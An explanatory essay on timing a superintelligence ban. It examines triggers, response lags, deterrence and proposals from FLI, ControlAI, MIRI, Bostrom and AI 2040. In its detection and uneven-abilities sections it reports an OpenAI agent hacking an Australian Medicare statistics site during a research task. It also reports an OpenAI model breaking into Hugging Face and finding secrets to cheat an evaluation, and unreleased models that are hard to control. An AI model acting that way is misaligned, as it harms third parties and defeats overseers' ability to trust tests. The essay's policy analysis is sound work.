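# Would a ban triggered at superintelligence take effect too late?

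## What a superintelligence ban would forbid, and when it would start to apply

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It is a step beyond human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans at most cognitive work. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but many of the leading AI companies intend to, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and members of the public want a law or treaty to stop them.

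A ban on superintelligence needs a trigger, meaning the fact that brings the prohibition into force against a particular system or activity. The trigger in drink-driving law is a certain amount of alcohol in the driver's blood. A trigger for superintelligence is harder to state, and two people who both favour a ban may have in mind moments that are months or even years apart in the development of the same model.

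### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the best-known call for a ban, which dates from 22 October 2025. Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) that the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

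The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. A context paragraph above this call describes superintelligence as AI that would be much better than every human at almost every kind of mental work. The statement has 71,390 signatures.

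Both conditions concern when the ban would end. The text doesn't specify what would trigger it for a particular company, who would make the company stop, or what anyone would measure to find out whether it had to. The signatories knew this, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, thought the Statement was common sense but "not an actual detailed policy proposal". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

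Dean Ball, a critic who writes on AI policy, thought the call for a ban relied too much on vagueness. He argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice than a ban on superintelligence would be. Tegmark's reply is a fair defence of a petition, but it is less helpful to a legislator, since child labour laws eventually had to name an age.

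Mowshowitz, who signed, came closer to defining a trigger. On his reading, nobody should take any action with a substantial chance of being "the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". Ordinary AI development could continue. But somebody would have to judge how likely a project is to produce a superintelligence before one exists, and the ban would not cover people whose work came earlier, because that work would not be the "proximate" cause.

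Even the definition of superintelligence varies between texts. The Statement refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, refers to "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at science, programming and strategy but stayed clumsy at some everyday jobs might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from the campaign group ControlAI instead defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, sets the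 bar lower, at AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

A ban triggered at superintelligence itself (an endpoint trigger) would therefore take effect at different times depending on how the text defines superintelligence. For example, a model might be able to defeat a police force well before it could beat every human at every kind of thinking.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British text in Parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government will not back it, Figueiredo (2026) reported on 8 September in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's draft is still useful because it settles matters that the Statement leaves open.

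### How a frontier model comes to exist

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is developed in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes these stages in detail. A ban could apply at any of them.

A developer first needs data centres full of specialised chips and researchers who can work out how to use them. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The size of such a project is usually measured by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications, used to train the model. A ban at this stage could stop the construction of data centres or forbid a line of research. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt new data centres until Congress passes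 a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. ControlAI's draft would outlaw automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and improve AI systems. Such research could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then improves AI even faster.

Next comes pretraining. The developer gathers huge amounts of text, images and other data and runs it through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. When the model makes a mistake, the training software slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. When the run ends, the weights are the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A ban at this stage would forbid anyone to start a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. The Future of Life Institute asked for something close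 to that in March 2023, in an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A compute limit is convenient because the developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts, while nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities at that point.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines in post-training. Engineers show the model worked examples of the tasks they want it to do. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Post-training takes less compute than pretraining, but a growing share of recent progress has come from it and from letting models compute for longer when people use them. A cap that counted only pretraining compute would miss that progress. ControlAI's draft also covers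 post-training, by obliging ministers to require that developers not reward a model for getting better at certain dangerous skills.

Developers alternate between training and testing a model until the results satisfy them, so testing is not just a final check. A law could require a developer to stop once a test shows that a model has a listed ability, but the model's weights would already exist by then.

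The developer can now put the model to work inside the company. Engineers surround it with software that lets it use tools, make plans and pursue goals with little human help. Running a trained model, which is called inference, also needs chips, though far fewer for a single copy than training does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know very little about this internal use. Internal use matters a great deal to the design of a ban, because a model that does AI research can do all of it without ever being released to customers. An Anthropic spokesperson made the general point to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A ban at this stage would forbid the company to run the model at all, or to run it for certain purposes.

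A ban could also cover release. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can later withdraw. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models. A ban on release would work rather like medicine licensing, where a firm may make a drug in its laboratory but may not sell it without approval. A ban on release alone would not restrict a company's internal use of its models.

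Copying is the last stage and the hardest to undo. People download open weights, and thieves may steal closed ones. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A ban at this stage would have to forbid possession. Under ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts a developer must order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the weights, including every copy and backup. That order is simple to carry out while there is one copy in one building, but becomes harder as copies spread.

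In practice the stages overlap, because developers keep training models after release. There may be no single day on which a model is finished, so a law about finished systems has to pick a date.

### Finished systems, attempts and precursors

A ban can target a finished superintelligence, an attempt to build one, or a precursor, which is a capability, input or activity that helps bring one about. ControlAI's draft covers all three with separate offences and duties that work very differently.

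The rule on finished systems makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligence. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would have to show that the system exists and can defeat the authorities. This makes the rule a pure endpoint trigger. The police who would enforce it are among the authorities that such a system can, by definition, defeat.

The draft would make it an offence to attempt to develop a superintelligence, with a penalty of up to life imprisonment. This covers anyone who intentionally engages in activities designed to develop one, and anyone who acts with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. A company could therefore break the law on the first day of a project, before any system exists. Intention may be easy to prove, given how many companies announce the goal. Recklessness is harder to prove, because a court would have to decide how likely a project was to produce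 something that nobody has ever built. The draft addresses this with a presumption based on precursors to superintelligence. If the work has materially improved one of several listed skills, such as hacking or manipulating people without human direction, the court would presume that there was a substantial risk and then consider whether a reasonable person would have gone ahead.

If a law targets precursors directly, nobody has to prove anything about superintelligence. The draft is stricter about some precursors than others. Compute suppliers designated by the minister would have to keep a register of their customers, developers would have to take specified precautions against improving the listed skills, and automated AI research would be a crime outright. The drawback is that these rules would also apply to many people who rent chips or train models to find security flaws but will never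 come near superintelligence.

The choice of target also affects how early a ban can apply. A rule against finished systems can hardly apply before testing, because until then nobody knows what the model can do. A rule against attempts or precursors can apply before anyone has bought a chip. The Statement uses the word "development", which suggests attempts. But if officials wait for proof that a model is superintelligent before they call the project an attempt, a ban on development becomes a ban on finished systems, however the statute is worded.

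### The question of timing

Whether a ban that applies only at superintelligence would come too late to prevent harm depends largely on two lengths of time. The window is the time from a given level of capability, such as human-level AI, to superintelligence if nobody intervenes. The response lag is the time people need to notice that a system has met the trigger, decide what to do and do it. If the trigger is human-level AI and the window is shorter than the lag, the order to stop comes too late to prevent superintelligence. If the trigger is superintelligence itself, there is no window left, and preventing harm depends on whether people can still switch the system off and find every copy. Sobel urged Parliament to treat superintelligence as a national security threat "while we still have time to act", and the dispute is over which trigger would leave enough time.

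Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The problem had been open since 1859, and some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Mills learned from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field.

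## The case that a rule aimed at superintelligence comes too late

A ban triggered at superintelligence would not yet apply to any of these unreleased models, however hard they are to contain. Some people who want superintelligence banned see this as a serious flaw, because they expect that by the time the ban did apply to a model, nobody could do much about that model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has argued this at length. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They offer it as one way to put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice, but they want the halt to begin before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research. The treaty would therefore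 cap the size of training runs.

### Why not wait and pause later?

Scher and colleagues argue that AI researchers have no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a government that plans to stop just short of them may overshoot. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that testing doesn't remove this uncertainty, because nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

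It is hard to predict when AI will become too dangerous, but that doesn't settle when to stop developing it. The danger might be far off. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think stopping too late would be much worse than stopping too early. A government that stops too early loses some years of benefits and can start again, while one that stops too late may not get another chance. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could agree with them about prediction and still prefer to wait.

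They also argue that enforcement becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Until then, a government only has to control training, but afterwards it also has to control inference everywhere somebody might have a copy. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

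Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either. Developers routinely save many copies of the weights during training, spread over many chips. A company could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a system, and models that someone could modify to do either.

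The low cost of running a model makes it very difficult to stop people possessing and misusing it, but that doesn't mean anyone with a copy could race to superintelligence. A thief with a few GPUs could run one copy, but a company that wanted thousands of copies doing AI research around the clock would still need a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

Recent events may have strengthened the argument, which is awkward for MIRI. Scher said in August 2025 that banning large training runs while leaving inference alone would suit a world in which nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If somebody had, a different restriction would be needed. A year later, Barnett still assumed that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous. Reports then emerged in November 2026 of models that Anthropic and OpenAI struggle to contain. If even one of them meets Barnett's definition, a ban on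 further training would come too late to be enough, and governments would also need to control what the companies do with the models they already have.

Finally, waiting makes a ban harder to enforce. AI chips spread through ordinary sales and smuggling, and governments may build secret facilities as they come to see AI as a military asset. Algorithms also improve, so training a model to a given level of capability takes fewer operations over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 of the same chips two years from now. Barnett cites other estimates as high as a factor of sixty a year, which would reduce the number of chips to about three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations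 needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Barnett sorts these losses by how easily a government could reverse them. A government could, for instance, reduce the political influence of AI companies. It would be difficult to find chips again once they have scattered, and almost impossible to undo an algorithmic discovery or the creation of a dangerous model.

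The spread of AI chips is a better argument for preparing early than for halting early. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and Scher thinks that about three factories make the crucial part of nearly all the chips. Governments could record where the chips go without stopping anyone from training anything. Barnett recommends this and says such measures don't amount to a halt. A government that took them could wait longer before halting development. But chip records wouldn't slow the improvement of algorithms, which would require restrictions on research.

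### The timing condition

The general point behind all this is a comparison between the window and the response lag. Let W be the window that opens when a system meets the trigger, and divide the lag into the time for detection (D), for choosing what to do (C) and for enforcement (E). The trigger works as an alarm only if

W > D + C + E.

At superintelligence itself, W is zero by definition, while D, C and E are all greater than zero, even for a very well-prepared government. A ban triggered at that point therefore can't prevent superintelligence, however efficiently the government acts.

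A ban triggered at superintelligence would take effect only after superintelligence exists. Catastrophe might not follow at once, because a superintelligence might stay under control for a time or do nothing harmful, but many supporters of a ban don't believe anyone could count on this. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, "we would have no means of controlling it". Anyone who accepts that needs a ban to work before superintelligence arrives. It might do so by deterring companies from trying to build one, but that effect would come from the threat of punishment rather than from detecting superintelligence once it exists.

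### How long people take to respond

Detection, the first component of the lag, is the easiest to underestimate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that can use tools and pursue a task without step-by-step instructions) broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

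OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then hacked the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible government agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email the next day and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

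That makes about 92 days from the breach to the prime minister's office, 83 of which had passed before OpenAI sent its email. Faster officials could therefore have saved a few days at most, while OpenAI could have saved nearly three months by watching its agents more closely and reporting promptly. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

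According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident's impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. People would presumably watch for superintelligence more carefully than for a break-in at a statistics website. But in this case the company searched its own records and then wrote to the government, which might not get such help next time. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports a similar lapse, in which OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

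Governments would still need time to act after detecting superintelligence. The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether existing law was adequate, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. An AI treaty could take longer. Katja Grace, who thinks AI development should pause as soon as possible, argues that "we can't pause on a dime" (Grace 2026, *AI pause: the case for ASAP*). Grace expects that by the time people feel confident that models are dangerous, it will be very late to start building the systems needed for a pause. A commenter on the post listed the steps: win over the public and politicians, work out the details, negotiate, negotiate again when the first round fails, and then probably agree on a start date two years away.

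Other readers thought this was too gloomy. They pointed out that the US government had just imposed controls on Anthropic's model Fable and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. One argued that the government could get perhaps 80% of the benefit of a proper pause by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details afterwards. This is the best evidence against the claim that governments are bound to be slow, and another reader who favoured early action said it had changed their mind somewhat.

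Delaying a release is easier than stopping development, though, and a company can keep improving a model that it isn't allowed to sell. An order to American companies also wouldn't bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government might issue the emergency order in days, but a lasting halt would need an agreement with China, and six months is a short time to negotiate one.

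### A worked example

How much the lag matters depends on the pace of AI progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a law has a trigger somewhere short of superintelligence, and that the remaining progress would take three years at the 2025 pace. That three-year window shrinks to 18 months if progress is twice as fast, and to 3.6 months if it is ten times as fast.

Suppose also that detection takes three months, about as long as in the Medicare case, and enforcement takes one. If the legislature has to pass a law after detection, and that takes 20 months, the total lag is 24 months. If the law is already in force and an official needs only one month to decide to apply it, the total is five months.

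| Pace of progress | Window | No law yet (24-month lag) | Law in force (5-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2025 | 36 months | 12 months to spare | 31 months to spare |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 6 months late | 13 months to spare |
| Ten times as fast | 3.6 months | 20.4 months late | 1.4 months late |

A government with no law succeeds only if progress runs at less than one and a half times the 2025 pace. Passing the law in advance raises that limit to just over seven times the 2025 pace. At ten times, a government that already has the law still fails unless it detects the problem faster or sets the trigger earlier. With a five-month lag, it would need to set the trigger at least 50 months of 2025-pace progress before superintelligence, rather than 36.

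The table assumes a steady pace, which makes late triggers look better than they would be if recursive self-improvement sped up progress. Suppose the first third of the distance is covered at the 2025 pace, the next third twice as fast and the last third ten times as fast. The whole distance then takes about 19 months, but the last third takes only five weeks. Officials who estimated the remaining time from the first year's pace would badly overestimate it, and a trigger two-thirds of the way along would be nearly as useless as one at the end.

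*The Problem*, an essay on the danger from superintelligence, treats a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence as likely, and Scher and colleagues think AI that does AI research might get there in months or a few years. If the step took decades, a government could set its trigger at human-level AI and have more than enough time to pass a law before superintelligence arrived. But a trigger set at superintelligence would leave no time, however slow the progress.

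### Uneven abilities

A second reason a trigger at superintelligence might come too late applies even if governments could respond instantly. The Statement's definition requires AI to outperform humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. AI improves at different tasks at different rates, so a system may acquire dangerous abilities long before it meets that definition.

Suppose AI overtakes the best humans at hacking in one year, at AI research in the next, and at judging what will make strangers laugh five years after that. If the definition of superintelligence includes that last task, superintelligence arrives only in the final year. By then, the hacking has been a problem for six years and the AI research for five. An AI can't beat people at every task before it beats them at the dangerous ones, so a trigger based on this definition can be on time or late, but not early. The word "essentially"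 allows some tasks to be excluded, but the definition doesn't specify which ones.

There is already good evidence that AI abilities arrive unevenly. Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the agent in the Medicare case hacked a government website while working on a task about health spending. Neither was a superintelligence. AI has tended to improve quickly at mathematics and programming because answers are easy to check, which makes these skills easy to train. Much of AI research is also easy to check, so the ability to do it could plausibly arrive early, and it would matter a great deal.

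The evidence doesn't establish that the early abilities are enough for the worst outcomes. A system might be superb at mathematics and hacking but unable to carry out a plan over many months. People could perhaps contain such a system, and then the ability to carry out long plans, which arrives later, would be the one that mattered. Barnett would reply that a model is dangerous if it can help build another model that could take over the world, even if it couldn't do so itself.

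This argument is also in some tension with the fear of a very fast final stretch. If AI that is good at AI research quickly acquires all the other abilities, the trigger will come only shortly after the danger begins. A critic of a trigger at superintelligence therefore can't claim both that the last ability will arrive long after the first dangerous one and that the final stretch will take only weeks. But the critic needs only one of these claims, because a ban could leave dangerous systems alone for years if progress is slow, and nobody would have time to respond if it is fast.

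A better definition would deal with the slow case. ControlAI's test is whether a system can defeat the authorities. This could cover a system that is superhuman at hacking but lacks other human abilities, such as a sense of humour. However, the system would meet the test only once the authorities had lost the power to switch it off.

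## The case for aiming at superintelligence itself, or for stopping late

A ban on superintelligence can work by deterring people from building one, even if nobody could switch it off once it existed. Supporters can therefore accept that the ban would give no useful warning and still want to pass it. Others take the timing problem seriously but want to stop as late as they safely can, because a pause may do the most good once human-level AI exists and researchers can study it. Some people doubt that there will be a short, decisive period for governments to miss.

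### Deterring the attempt

Much of criminal law's effect comes from deterring people from attempting crimes. If attempting to build a superintelligence is a crime, prosecutors can bring a case years before one exists, and developers know this when deciding whether to start.

A vague threshold may even help. If the ban covers anything that "might plausibly be a superintelligence", as Mowshowitz reads it, a developer who can't tell where the threshold is has to stay well below it, much as a driver who doesn't know how many drinks would put them over the legal limit may decide not to drink. ControlAI's draft relies on the same caution when it punishes recklessness.

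A ban might also suit many of the people it would restrict. Joe Benton, who used to work on safety at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). If they stop, less conscientious people take their place. A law that stops everyone at once would remove that reason for carrying on. Some developers would obey out of fear of prison, and others because they no longer had to worry about their rivals.

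Some critics think such a law would deter far too much. Ball told Kokotajlo and others that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worries about the demand to wait until it is safe, because he can't see how existing research could continue under that demand. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no clear test separates a superintelligent system from a current one. He concludes that a government could enforce the ban only by stopping all related research and taking today's leading models off the market.

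Mowshowitz answers part of this by pointing out that many of the Statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence for years, so by their own estimates a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development until then. This is a good reply to someone who is confident about when superintelligence will arrive, but it doesn't address Kaplan's view that nobody could tell whether it had.

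The more serious worry, for anyone who wants the ban to work, is that it would deter too little. Consider a developer who expects to win before any penalty arrives. Let s be the chance that the developer builds a superintelligence before anyone intervenes, G the value it places on doing so, F the cost of the penalty, and c the chance of punishment if it fails. If success would put the developer beyond punishment, then the attempt is worthwhile to it when

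s × G > (1 − s) × c × F.

With a 10% chance of success, an expected penalty (c × F) just over a ninth of the prize deters the attempt. At 50% the expected penalty has to exceed the whole prize, and at 90%, nine times the prize. So the threat of punishment is weakest when the developer is closest to finishing. By contrast, a bank robber who gets away with the money can still go to prison next year. Winning might not put a developer beyond the law if it couldn't control what it had built, but the calculation depends on what the developer believes.

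A modest prison sentence could deter AI developers who seem undeterred by a much larger danger that they share with everyone else. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. Resigning barely reduces a researcher's own risk of dying, because somebody else takes over the work, but it would let the researcher avoid the risk of prison.

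Deterrence also fails when a developer sincerely believes the next model falls below the line. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of being a superintelligence. Training any one of them would not seem reckless, but after twenty models the chance that at least one crossed the line is about a third. Competition makes this worse. If five companies each have a 90% chance of correctly judging that a step is too dangerous, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

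The usual remedy is to forbid an act that people can recognise before they do it. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Scientists can hardly be mistaken about whether they are doing that, and they didn't have to estimate how likely they were to produce a cloned person. A limit on training compute or a ban on automated AI research would give AI developers a similarly definite act to avoid. But developers would reach either trigger well before superintelligence, so this would no longer be a ban triggered at superintelligence.

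### Stopping when the systems exist

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for a late pause. It is by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, whom Bostrom compares to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient. Waiting is also risky, but the surgeons may become more skilled in the meantime.

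Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a well-behaved superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

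The result is startling, but it depends on there being only two options. Once waiting is possible, what matters is how quickly researchers can reduce the danger. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom's best waiting time is then

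t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula recommends waiting about eight months if safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. If the cut is 50% a year, the best wait is about two and a half years, and at 90% it is a little over one. Waiting isn't worth much when safety work is slow, and when it is very fast the work is soon done.

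Bostrom's argument for stopping late begins when he drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Until human-level AI exists, safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year, followed by a return to something like the earlier pace. In most of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for months or a few years after human-level AI becomes available, and in many it is even worth hurrying to reach that point.

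Stopping early may also use up public patience. Bostrom warns that people who sit through a pause that seems pointless may refuse a later one that would have helped, and that unheeded warnings lose credibility if no disaster follows. Something like that loss of credibility has already happened. Mowshowitz says that people have for years used the March 2023 pause letter to mock anyone who warns about future AI, even those who never wanted a pause.

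Many readers will object to the values in the calculation. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom himself wrote in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. If future generations count too, a delay of some decades does little harm compared with the risk of losing the whole future, and there is no reason to hurry at the start. A month of pausing late might still achieve more than a month of pausing early, but that would decide when to pause only if the total length of the pauses were limited. Otherwise, it would make sense to pause at both times.

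The windfall also depends on studying the new system safely and measuring it accurately. Having the real system in the laboratory doesn't guarantee either. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the model had gone to "extreme lengths" and found secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation. Even in Bostrom's model, tests are fairly weak and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. A system that cheated would weaken them further. Meanwhile, the weights would already exist and could be stolen.

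Bostrom finds it attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and the productive part of the pause he describes lasts more than a year. A rival would catch up with much of the safety progress still to be made. A longer pause would need an agreement, and Bostrom suggests one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

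Bostrom's proposal doesn't support a ban triggered at superintelligence. His pause begins when human-level AI becomes available and ends before anyone deploys it widely. He deliberately leaves the boundary between human-level AI and superintelligence vague, so it is hard to say how much of the pause would remain once AI reached superintelligence, but the trigger has to come before the pause ends.

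### A slowdown that takes ten years

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published a much longer version of the idea, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but doesn't predict it. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries advancing slowly under inspection. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

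The plan described in the review *Plan A by AI 2040* leaves most of its caution until late. AI's abilities would almost stop growing in about 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at nearly every task. Researchers would then have about five years to make it trustworthy before people hand over control. The review largely endorses the plan and gives another reason to wait: better AI could help enforce a slowdown, for example by monitoring laboratories or detecting lies. But its author thinks there may be only a modest gap between when AI is good enough to enforce a severe slowdown and when a slowdown is too late to help, and that governments would struggle to act within it.

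The danger can also build up during a late pause. Under Plan A, the deal would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 but let the stock of chips grow. Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. By that estimate, a burst that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

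The time available to respond can therefore shrink during the pause. A government that could have responded in time when it signed the deal might be far too slow when the deal broke down. Each country would also be tempted to cheat first, because it would know that a rival could win within days by cheating.

The review replies that speed may matter less than Davidson thinks. Researchers would understand AI much better after several more years of work, so a fast burst of progress in 2033 might be safer than a slow one in 2030. People and AIs would also have some control over its speed. Davidson accepts that the extra speed makes little difference if disaster is almost certain without the plan. But if the risk without the plan is only about 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented any sudden burst, then stockpiling chips could create the danger the pause is meant to avoid. He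 leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. It would be much easier for governments to relax that freeze later by bringing more chips online than to destroy existing data centres.

The plan would deter cheating by putting each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would put almost all of its centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other side. This again relies on deterrence, now between states, and Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. If the United States broke the AI deal, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own in return. China's leaders might have only hours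 to choose between certain, enormous economic damage and joining the race. They would choose the damage only if they were still convinced that a fast race was likely to end with AI in control.

### Promising now to stop later

A company or government can name a capability and promise to stop if it appears, instead of guessing the right date. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, its developer would need strong protections against theft and misuse, and would delay the model until it had them. The approach is attractive because people don't have to agree on when the ability will arrive. A sceptic who thinks it never will can sign the promise and expect it never to restrict them.

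A developer that has promised to stop has more to lose when the promise falls due than when it made the promise, because by then it has a valuable model and competitors close behind. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it committed in a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

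Four months later, Anthropic proposed a collective pause. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the company wanted developers to set up a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or stop if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic thought AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). But it said a pause would make sense only if widely respected. "Whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead," the company wrote, in a passage that Olson and Schechner quoted in the *Wall Street Journal*. It added that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

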